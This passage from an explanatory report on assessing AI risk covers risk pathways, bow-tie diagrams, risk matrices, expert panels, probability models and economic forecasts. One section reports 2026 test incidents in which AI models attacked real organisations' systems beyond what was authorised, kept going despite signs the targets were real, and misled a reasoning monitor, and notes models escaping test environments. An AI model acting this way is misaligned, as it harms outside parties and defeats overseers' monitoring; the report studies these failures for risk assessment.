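3. **Intermediate step:** industrial control systems receive unauthorised commands.
4. **Propagation:** many utilities have the same weakness, so the attack spreads.
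5. **Hazard near the harm:** the power grid fails.
6. **Affected domain:** society's infrastructure, where the harm is a long power cut.

Pathways to catastrophe can also be slow and undramatic. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. Small errors add up over many patients, other hospitals adopt similar models, doctors come to rely on them, and the health of a whole group suffers.

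Then the assessor works backward from the harm to what it would require. Wisakanto and colleagues trace mass manipulation of the public back to advanced modelling of human psychology, and from there to strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Working backward from the power cut might reveal a route that the forward search left off the list, such as one with no attacker, in which operators trust an AI system that misjudges demand.

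For each pathway, the assessor logs the main steps, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if an assumption proved false. In the power-cut pathway, one assumption might be that a model still under test cannot reach the internet. The assessor also logs estimates of likelihood and severity in broad bands.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense when the aim is to produce a list. But their tool, a spreadsheet, was still in early user testing in 2025, so it is too soon to say whether it finds more pathways than a good group discussion. They also admit that its ready-made examples may keep assessors focused on familiar risks.

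### A bow-tie for the 2026 testing incidents

The assumption about internet access failed in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a July report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's fuller analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case.

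The four incidents took place over seven test runs. In each run, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems. The incidents were far from a catastrophe, but an assessor can use them to check a bow-tie diagram against real events. Its central event is a model under test gaining unauthorised access to an outside system.

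| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier | What happened to the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | The test environment has a live internet connection | Isolation from the internet | It failed because of the misconfiguration |
| **Left** | The model looks for the answer outside the exercise | Instructions that name the permitted targets | It was missing from all the instructions |
| **Left** | The model discounts signs that a system is real, or carries on regardless | Training in safe behaviour | It failed, to varying degrees |
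| **Left** | The model has the skill to attack | The safeguards in released models | Anthropic had switched them off, as is standard in such tests |
| **Right** | The attack goes on for hours | Monitoring that blocks harmful actions as they happen | It was missing; Anthropic has since added it |
| **Right** | Outsiders lose data or run harmful software | Quick detection and warning | It came late: Anthropic found a January incident only in August |

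Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but two other cases from the same summer show why a company shouldn't cross the event off its list after correcting its network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A connection can therefore exist by accident, by choice or because the model made one, and all three causes belong on the left side of the diagram.

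The causes within the models are harder to establish. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By September, it regretted making such a strong claim about the models' beliefs. Its researchers had taken the case that worried them most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and re-run the model from points within the original run, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

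Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

The bow-tie diagram also does not show a link between two barriers. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three July incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The same biased reasoning had weakened both the model's restraint and the check on it, which the diagram shows as separate barriers. An analyst using STPA would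 be more likely to find the link, because they would treat the monitor as a source of signals and ask what could make it wrong.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to remove the pathway from the list. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world.

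The incidents also weaken Koessler and Schuett's case for excluding techniques that prevent human error in routine work. They excluded these techniques because AI companies seemed to have no routine task that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. Configuring a test environment may now be such a task. Koessler and Schuett had proposed reconsidering the techniques if employees came to oversee dangerous AI systems.

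### Events that nobody has listed

People could have foreseen incidents of this kind, though a list of risks can include the general pathway and still miss the specific version that happens. Koessler and Schuett had already sketched a bow-tie diagram in 2023 for a model that copies itself during training, and Wisakanto and colleagues name unrestricted internet access among the aspects to examine. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

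Sorting known risks into a grid exposes some gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI accidents by technical cause and by route to catastrophe, and found that some combinations had no account. Koessler and Schuett used another classification to derive a risk that the classification's creators had not mentioned, a collapse of food supplies after people come to trust AI systems too much. But a grid can show only combinations of the categories its makers thought of.

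Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the central limit on AI risk analysis is events that nobody has listed. When a regulator assesses a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and the question is how often the drug will cause it. With the most advanced AI, they argue, nobody can name all the possible events. Probability theory normally assigns numbers to distinct events that someone can describe, so an assessor has no complete set to work with. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before, which discourages them from imagining more.

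Their remedy comes from terrorism insurance. A US law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb containing radioactive material in Atlanta and specified the street corner, the hour and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, in repeated rounds. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, ideally including a point where someone could have prevented it. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes the next story.

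The people who write the stories should not also estimate their probabilities. Writers may produce a vivid and terrifying story, and separate underwriters can then judge that its probability is close to zero. This separation protects against panic as well as complacency, but only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues concede that if both groups exaggerate, the process could lead a regulator to ban or delay something it should have allowed. They add that a story about the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest rules, since the exercise should also consider how people would respond.

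They also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. Let λ be the expected number of imagined catastrophes per year, ξ the average loss from each, and π the chance that the analyst would have allowed for them anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of yearly losses is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If λ is 0.01 (one event per century), ξ is $500 billion and π is 0.2, the analyst counts $1 billion a year instead of $5 billion. But the formula measures this shortfall against the speculators' own estimates, so it cannot show that those estimates are right.

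Nothing else can show it yet either, because the events have not happened. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' loss figures average out to zero. But if all the underwriters err in the same direction, further rounds won't correct the error. Writers may also favour dramatic events, events like those already on the list and subjects they know well. The method excludes slow changes by design, so it would miss the pathway that runs through biased diagnoses.

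The main limitation is that the process misses events nobody has imagined, and people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that few remain. An assessor still has to assign a probability to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and the rounds could provide a little evidence for it. If the tenth round still produces serious pathways unlike the earlier ones, the list is probably far from complete. If several different teams find nothing new, the list may be closer to complete, or the teams may think alike.

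Publishing the stories is also risky because terrorists could learn from them, and an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers could learn which actions the overseers are prepared to detect and choose others. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private, but acknowledge that secrecy would make it harder to share and combine information about the scenarios.

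## Estimating the probability and severity of harm

Once the government in the example has a list of pathways, it must estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. It can express these estimates in words, broad bands or exact numbers, and get them from one expert, a structured panel or a mathematical model.

### Words, bands or numbers

Words are the quickest way to express a probability, but people interpret them very differently. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A minister who reads that an AI catastrophe is a "serious possibility" likewise cannot tell what odds the writers meant.

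Numbers remove this ambiguity. Touzet and colleagues add that a number for each step of a pathway shows where AI increases the risk most, and therefore where a safeguard would help most. But people tend to trust numbers more than they should, especially precise ones. For example, nobody knows enough to put the probability of something that has never happened at exactly 3.7 per cent.

As a compromise, the assessor can give the probability as a band, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The British government's National Risk Register similarly plots pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats on one grid of likelihood and impact.

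### A scale from car crashes to world wars

Wisakanto and colleagues provide bands designed for AI. Their scale for severity has six levels:

| Severity level | Deaths (at least) | Event of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Marginal but non-trivial** | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| **2. Tragic** | 20 | A plane crash |
| **3. Severe** | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| **4. Devastating** | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
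| **5. Extreme** | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| **6. Globally catastrophic** | 500 million | A third world war |

Each level also has equivalents in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and political disorder, so an assessor can put a financial crash and an epidemic on the same scale.

The likelihood scale has nine levels. Level 8 covers anything with at least a 1 in 10 chance, such as rolling a six. Each level below it covers chances ten times smaller, down to level 1, which covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for practically impossible events, with a chance below 1 in a trillion. The scale has no level for chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, but few assessors could tell such small probabilities apart.

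To place a pathway on the scale, the assessor estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies. For the pathway to a long power cut, the assessor might reason like this (the numbers are invented):

- There is a 1 in 2 chance that criminals get a sufficiently skilled model within ten years.
- If they do, there is a 1 in 5 chance that they use it to break into the control systems of a power company.
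- If they break in, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the failure spreads across the country.

The result is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/20, or 1 in 200, which is likelihood level 6. If the power cut would kill about 2,000 people, its severity level is 3.

A test result can help estimate the probability of one step in a pathway, but it is not the probability of the whole pathway. If testers get past a model's safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would treat this as partial evidence about whether criminals could get past it, and would ask how closely the test resembled a real attack.

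When a team makes the assessment, its members first estimate separately and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, they use the highest estimate that seems well justified. The summary likewise reports the highest risk level that any scenario received. Both rules protect against underestimating a single scenario, but the summary can still understate the total risk. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will, but the highest level is the same as it would be for one scenario alone. Readers can see the difference only from the accompanying count of scenarios.

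### Where risk matrices go wrong

Wisakanto and colleagues use a risk matrix, which assigns each pair of likelihood and severity levels a risk level from 0 to 9. They rate the power cut 5. Matrices are popular because they are easy to read. But in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can clearly and correctly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes fewer than one in ten. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox also found that when severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

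AI risks largely fit that pattern, and wrong rankings are easy to find in the AI matrix. A 1 in 5 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 200 and a risk level of 7. A 1 in 2,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 400 million has an expected death toll of 200,000, a thousand times as high, but a risk level of only 6. A government that started with the highest risk level would deal with the accident first.

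Extinction fits the scale even less well. The top severity level starts at 500 million deaths and has no upper limit, so it includes both extinction and disasters that most people would survive. The risk levels stop at 9, so a 1 in 5 chance of a war that kills 4 million people and a 1 in 50 chance of human extinction both get a 9. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected deaths are 800,000 for the war and 160 million for extinction, not counting the generations that would never be born.

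A matrix is still useful for first sorting a long list of risks. But the government should keep the underlying estimates of likelihood and severity, compare them when choosing between risks, and record extinction separately.

### One expert or a panel

A single expert can provide estimates in an afternoon, but the government then can't see how much other experts disagree. Experts are also prone to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Someone who had just read about AI models attacking real companies during the 2026 tests might well overestimate how often such attacks will happen.

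Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels, formal procedures and training in calibration. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

One formal procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 risks, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

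Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against the risks. The experts also rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to the risks, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for addressing them.

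These are the five risks with the highest average severity, with the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
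| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10 per cent. With pragmatic measures, five did, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none fell below 5 per cent.

### How to read the panel's numbers

These numbers are alarming, but the experts' one in five chance of catastrophe includes outcomes far less severe than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody could qualify. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have given probabilities between 0.01 and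 0.35 per cent for 2030.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. They would shrink if more experts took part, even if the level of disagreement stayed the same. The experts disagreed widely, most of all about catastrophic outcomes. Some thought the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals was implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

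The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated. For example, a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If eighteen risks of 10 per cent were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe.

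The panel may also be more worried than other experts, since some members volunteered and all of them rated the subjects they work on. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

It would be risky for the government to use the last column to estimate what its required safeguards would achieve, because the experts received only a brief description of the measures and may have imagined very different policies. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, although it too depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth by severity.

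### Simulating steps that depend on each other

A panel's estimates can also be used as inputs to a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk of an attack without AI, then models how AI changes that risk, using estimates from a panel of people and a panel of language models. It links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it.

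Such models commonly use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays through a scenario thousands of times with different inputs. Suppose that a pathway has three steps and that everything depends on how good the attackers' AI model is at hacking. If the model is strong, each step has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it is weak, each has a 10 per cent chance. The assessor considers strong and weak equally likely. The computer then does the following:

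1. It picks "strong" or "weak" at random.
2. It sets the probability of all three steps accordingly.
3. It multiplies the three probabilities and records the result.
4. It repeats this many times and reports the average and the spread.

About half the runs give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and the others give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so the average risk is 6.3 per cent. If the assessor had ignored the shared cause and treated the steps as unrelated, each step would have had an average probability of 30 per cent, and the estimated risk would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, which is less than half as high.

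Touzet and colleagues give a similar warning about phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords. A simple model treats each attempt as independent, but attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are more dangerous. Dependence can also reduce a risk. If a break-in at one power company leads others to disconnect their control systems, the attack is less likely to spread than a simple model predicts.

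The assessor can update the inputs when new evidence arrives. Suppose a safeguard seems equally likely to block 99 per cent of attacks or only 70 per cent. If it then blocks all ten attacks in a test, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher figure from 50 to 97 per cent. This update is valid only if the testers tried as hard as real attackers would.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of existential risk from AI also works by multiplying steps. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, published it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

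| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
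| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Changing a single step can shift the result by about this much, since raising the third from 40 to 80 per cent would double it.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

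Carlsmith used one number for each step, although he was very unsure about several of them. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, argued that this choice matters a great deal. Bates asked 42 people, including 14 self-described experts, to estimate the probability of each step in a similar series. Their answers implied an overall risk between 10 and 50 per cent.

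Bates then treated the spread of answers for each step as a range of possible values. A computer picked one value for each step, multiplied them and repeated the process many times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed the method to study why humanity has found no sign of alien civilisations. In Bates's simulation, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system was more likely than not to be below 3 per cent, and the essay's best estimate was 1.6 per cent. The Future Fund had said it would have to change its priorities if the risk were as low as 3 per cent.

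An invented case shows where the low figures come from. There are six independent steps, and the assessor thinks each one is equally likely to have a probability of 0.2 or 0.95. That makes 64 equally likely combinations:

| Steps with probability 0.95 | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.006% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.69% |
| 4 | 15 | 3.3% |
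| 5 | 6 | 15.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 73.5% |

The median risk across the 64 combinations is about 0.7 per cent, and 42 of them give a risk below 3 per cent. A catastrophe needs all six steps, so a few low probabilities make the product tiny. The mean risk is much higher, at about 3.6 per cent, which is the average probability of each step, 0.575, raised to the sixth power.

### Why the mean matters for expected loss

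Suppose that the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If rⱼ is the risk in combination j, the expected number of deaths is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₄) / 64 × 100 million

The mean risk gives about 3.6 million expected deaths, while the median would give about 700,000. The median is too low here because it doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the worst combinations. The seven combinations with a risk above 15 per cent account for 72 per cent of the expected deaths.

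The mean is also the right estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. If someone picked one of the 64 combinations at random, a catastrophe would follow about 3.6 per cent of the time.

Using distributions also does not lower the mean. When the steps are independent, multiplying their average probabilities gives the same mean as the full simulation. So if the government wants to know how much harm to expect, Bates's argument gives it no reason to replace the mean with a lower number.

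There is still a good argument for research. In the invented case, a government that found out which combination was true would probably learn that the risk is under 1 per cent, and could then relax its rules. But it would have about a 1 in 9 chance of learning that the risk is above 15 per cent, in which case it might want a halt. Bates drew a similar conclusion and recommended spending much more on finding out whether the real risk is high or low. The essay singled out the question of whether people could stop an AI system that had already acquired substantial resources. The self-described experts put the chance of failure at about 3 in 4, while the other respondents put it at about 1 in 2.

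### Correlated steps and missing routes

Bates's low figures depend on the steps varying independently, and there are good reasons to doubt this. If it is very hard to give AI systems the right goals, the systems are more likely to seek power, developers are more likely to fail to notice, and attempts to correct the systems are more likely to fail. The survey answers may also be linked, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others. Picking each step's value from a different person would then create mixtures of optimism and pessimism that hardly anyone believes.

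If a single hidden fact determined the probabilities of all six steps in the invented case, so that all being 0.2 and all being 0.95 were equally likely, the average for each step would still be 0.575. But the mean risk would rise from 3.6 to about 37 per cent, halfway between 0.006 and 73.5 per cent. Even a 1 in 5 chance that such a fact exists would raise the mean to about 10 per cent.

The list of steps may also be wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the campaign into six stages and giving him a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that a 2 per cent forecast was wrong, but dividing an event into enough stages makes almost anything look unlikely, unless the later probabilities rise to reflect success in the earlier stages. A candidate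 who has survived four stages is probably stronger than they seemed at the start.

A chain of steps also describes only one route. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a risk of 3.6 per cent, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. A model may also overestimate the risk by leaving out something that would prevent the catastrophe, such as a frightening accident that leads governments to act in time. Bates acknowledged that the results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure. Simulation doesn't test those assumptions, since it only varies the numbers inside a given model. A better check is to have several people build models separately and compare the results.

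### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely on the judgement of forecasters, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

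A good record on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.01 per cent chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks slightly better, but there was a 37 per cent chance of that result even if the first forecaster's estimates were right. So even 100 events can't clearly separate two sets of estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a record of outcomes at all.

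Forecasters also disagree substantially about the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the probability of it happening by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median estimate among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, was 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a stranger's intuition isn't one. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

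One reply is that a government makes this judgement even if it doesn't write it down. In the example, required safeguards cost 30 billion dollars a year, or 300 billion over ten years. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country 30 trillion dollars. On expected losses alone, the safeguards are then worth their price if they cut its probability over the ten years by at least 1 percentage point. A government that rejects them because of their cost is acting as if the reduction is smaller, and its estimate is no more reliable than anyone else's.

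Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for the largest harms, decision-makers should focus on whether the danger is plausible and enormous, and don't need a precise probability. On its own, this argument goes too far, since anyone can imagine a small chance of a gigantic disaster and use it to justify almost any restriction. It is more convincing when the assessor has to write out the pathway to harm and defend each step.

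Estimates for individual steps are also much easier to check than an estimate for extinction. Testers can measure how often a model gets past a safeguard, and the incidents of 2026 gave direct evidence that models sometimes attack real systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore applies fully to a single probability of extinction, but less to an estimate of whether criminals could break into a power company. Some steps in Carlsmith's estimate are easier to test than others, and the hardest are those about humanity permanently losing power.

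The government can allow for this by using a range of estimates and checking whether the range affects the decision. If its advisers think the safeguards would cut the risk by between 2 and 10 percentage points, every estimate exceeds the 1 point needed to justify the cost, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the range runs from 0.1 to 5 points, the decision depends on which adviser is right, and the government needs either better evidence or a decision method that relies less on probabilities.

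## Testing whether AI's impact is overestimated

Most of these estimates assume AI will become powerful and widespread enough to matter on this scale. If it doesn't, the government in the example could spend 300 billion dollars over ten years on safeguards it barely needed.

People who call AI overhyped can mean three different things:

- **Stalling:** AI systems will stop getting much more capable.
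- **Slow spread:** capable systems will exist, but organisations will take decades to put them to use.
- **Small effect:** people will use AI widely, but it will change little about how much they produce or how well they live.

A forecast of large impact fails if AI does not become capable enough, does not spread widely, or has little effect once it has spread, so the assessor should estimate the chance of each separately. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that it then spreads widely, and a 60 per cent chance that widespread AI has a large effect. The chance that the forecast comes true is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21 per cent. If new test results raise the first estimate from 70 to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises only to 28.5 per cent. Most news about AI concerns what models can do, which directly affects only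 the first estimate. It may affect the others indirectly, since a very capable system could help a company to install it.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, Acemoglu reasoned, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. Splitting the share into two parts gives

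gain in productivity = E × A × C

- E is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, about 20 per cent.
- A is the share of those tasks in which using AI would pay within ten years, about 23 per cent.
- C is the average cost saving, about 15 per cent. In experiments with writers and customer-service staff, AI had cut labour costs by about 27 per cent, and labour is a little over half of the total cost.

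The result is about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.5 per cent because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The formula is useful even to someone who rejects the result. E depends mostly on what AI can do, A on how fast it spreads and C on how much it helps. Anyone who expects a boom therefore has to say which number is wrong and by how much. All three numbers came from early evidence. The figure for E reflects what people thought language models could do around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and the figure for A came from a study of computer vision. If E and A were both 50 per cent and C were 30 per cent, the gain would be 7.5 per cent over ten years, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

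Other economists have published estimates across most of that range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in 2025 that AI would make the economy only 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, which is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate.

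The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Acemoglu did not expect either to matter much within ten years, but they are the main reason other economists expect much faster growth.

### Why spread may be slow

The fullest case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities. They argue that AI will change society over decades, at a speed that people and institutions largely control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

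Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, individuals and firms deciding to use those products, and the wider changes that make the products worthwhile. Each stage has its own speed limit. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. The hospital has good reason to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

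Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners had replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which required new buildings and new skills.

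Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what would change their minds. In late 2025 they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, published a list of points on which they agree. One was that AI able to match people at essentially all mental work would not be a normal technology if it were developed and adopted soon. Their case therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factory, a sufficiently capable AI system might help redesign a hospital's procedures, though it still couldn't make the regulator or the patients trust it.

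### What economists expect from capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked people to assume a level of capability and then forecast the economy, which keeps stalling apart from the other two claims. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

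- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

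The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. A capability counts only if AI performs the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45 per cent and the rapid one 13 per cent. The public gave the rapid scenario 18 per cent, the highest figure of any group.

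These are the economists' median forecasts for the United States in 2030. The growth figures are five-year averages.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic growth per year** | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| **Growth in output per hour of work** | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| **Unemployment** | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| **Work hours assisted by generative AI** | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
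| **Workers' share of output** | 55% | 54% | 52% | 54.3% |

In these forecasts, the American economy grows by 3.3 per cent even if machines surpass people at most tasks. That would be good by recent standards, but the economy has grown faster in the past, so the forecasts do not predict a new industrial revolution. The economists' written reasons for not expecting faster growth include slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

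They expected larger changes by 2050. In the rapid scenario, growth reaches 3.5 per cent a year and the richest tenth of households hold 80 per cent of the wealth, a share last seen in the 1930s. The proportion of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent. It also falls in the slow scenario, to 59.2 per cent, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-percentage-point difference between the scenarios to AI. In an adult population of 270 million, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

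The AI specialists expected 5.3 per cent growth in the same scenario. The economists were very uncertain about their own forecast, with a median 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050.

The sample has weaknesses. The team invited 4,866 experts, but few took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted the answers to correct for this. Only two came from the team's list of well-known economists. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have kept their forecasts close to the historical average.

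### Why the experts disagree

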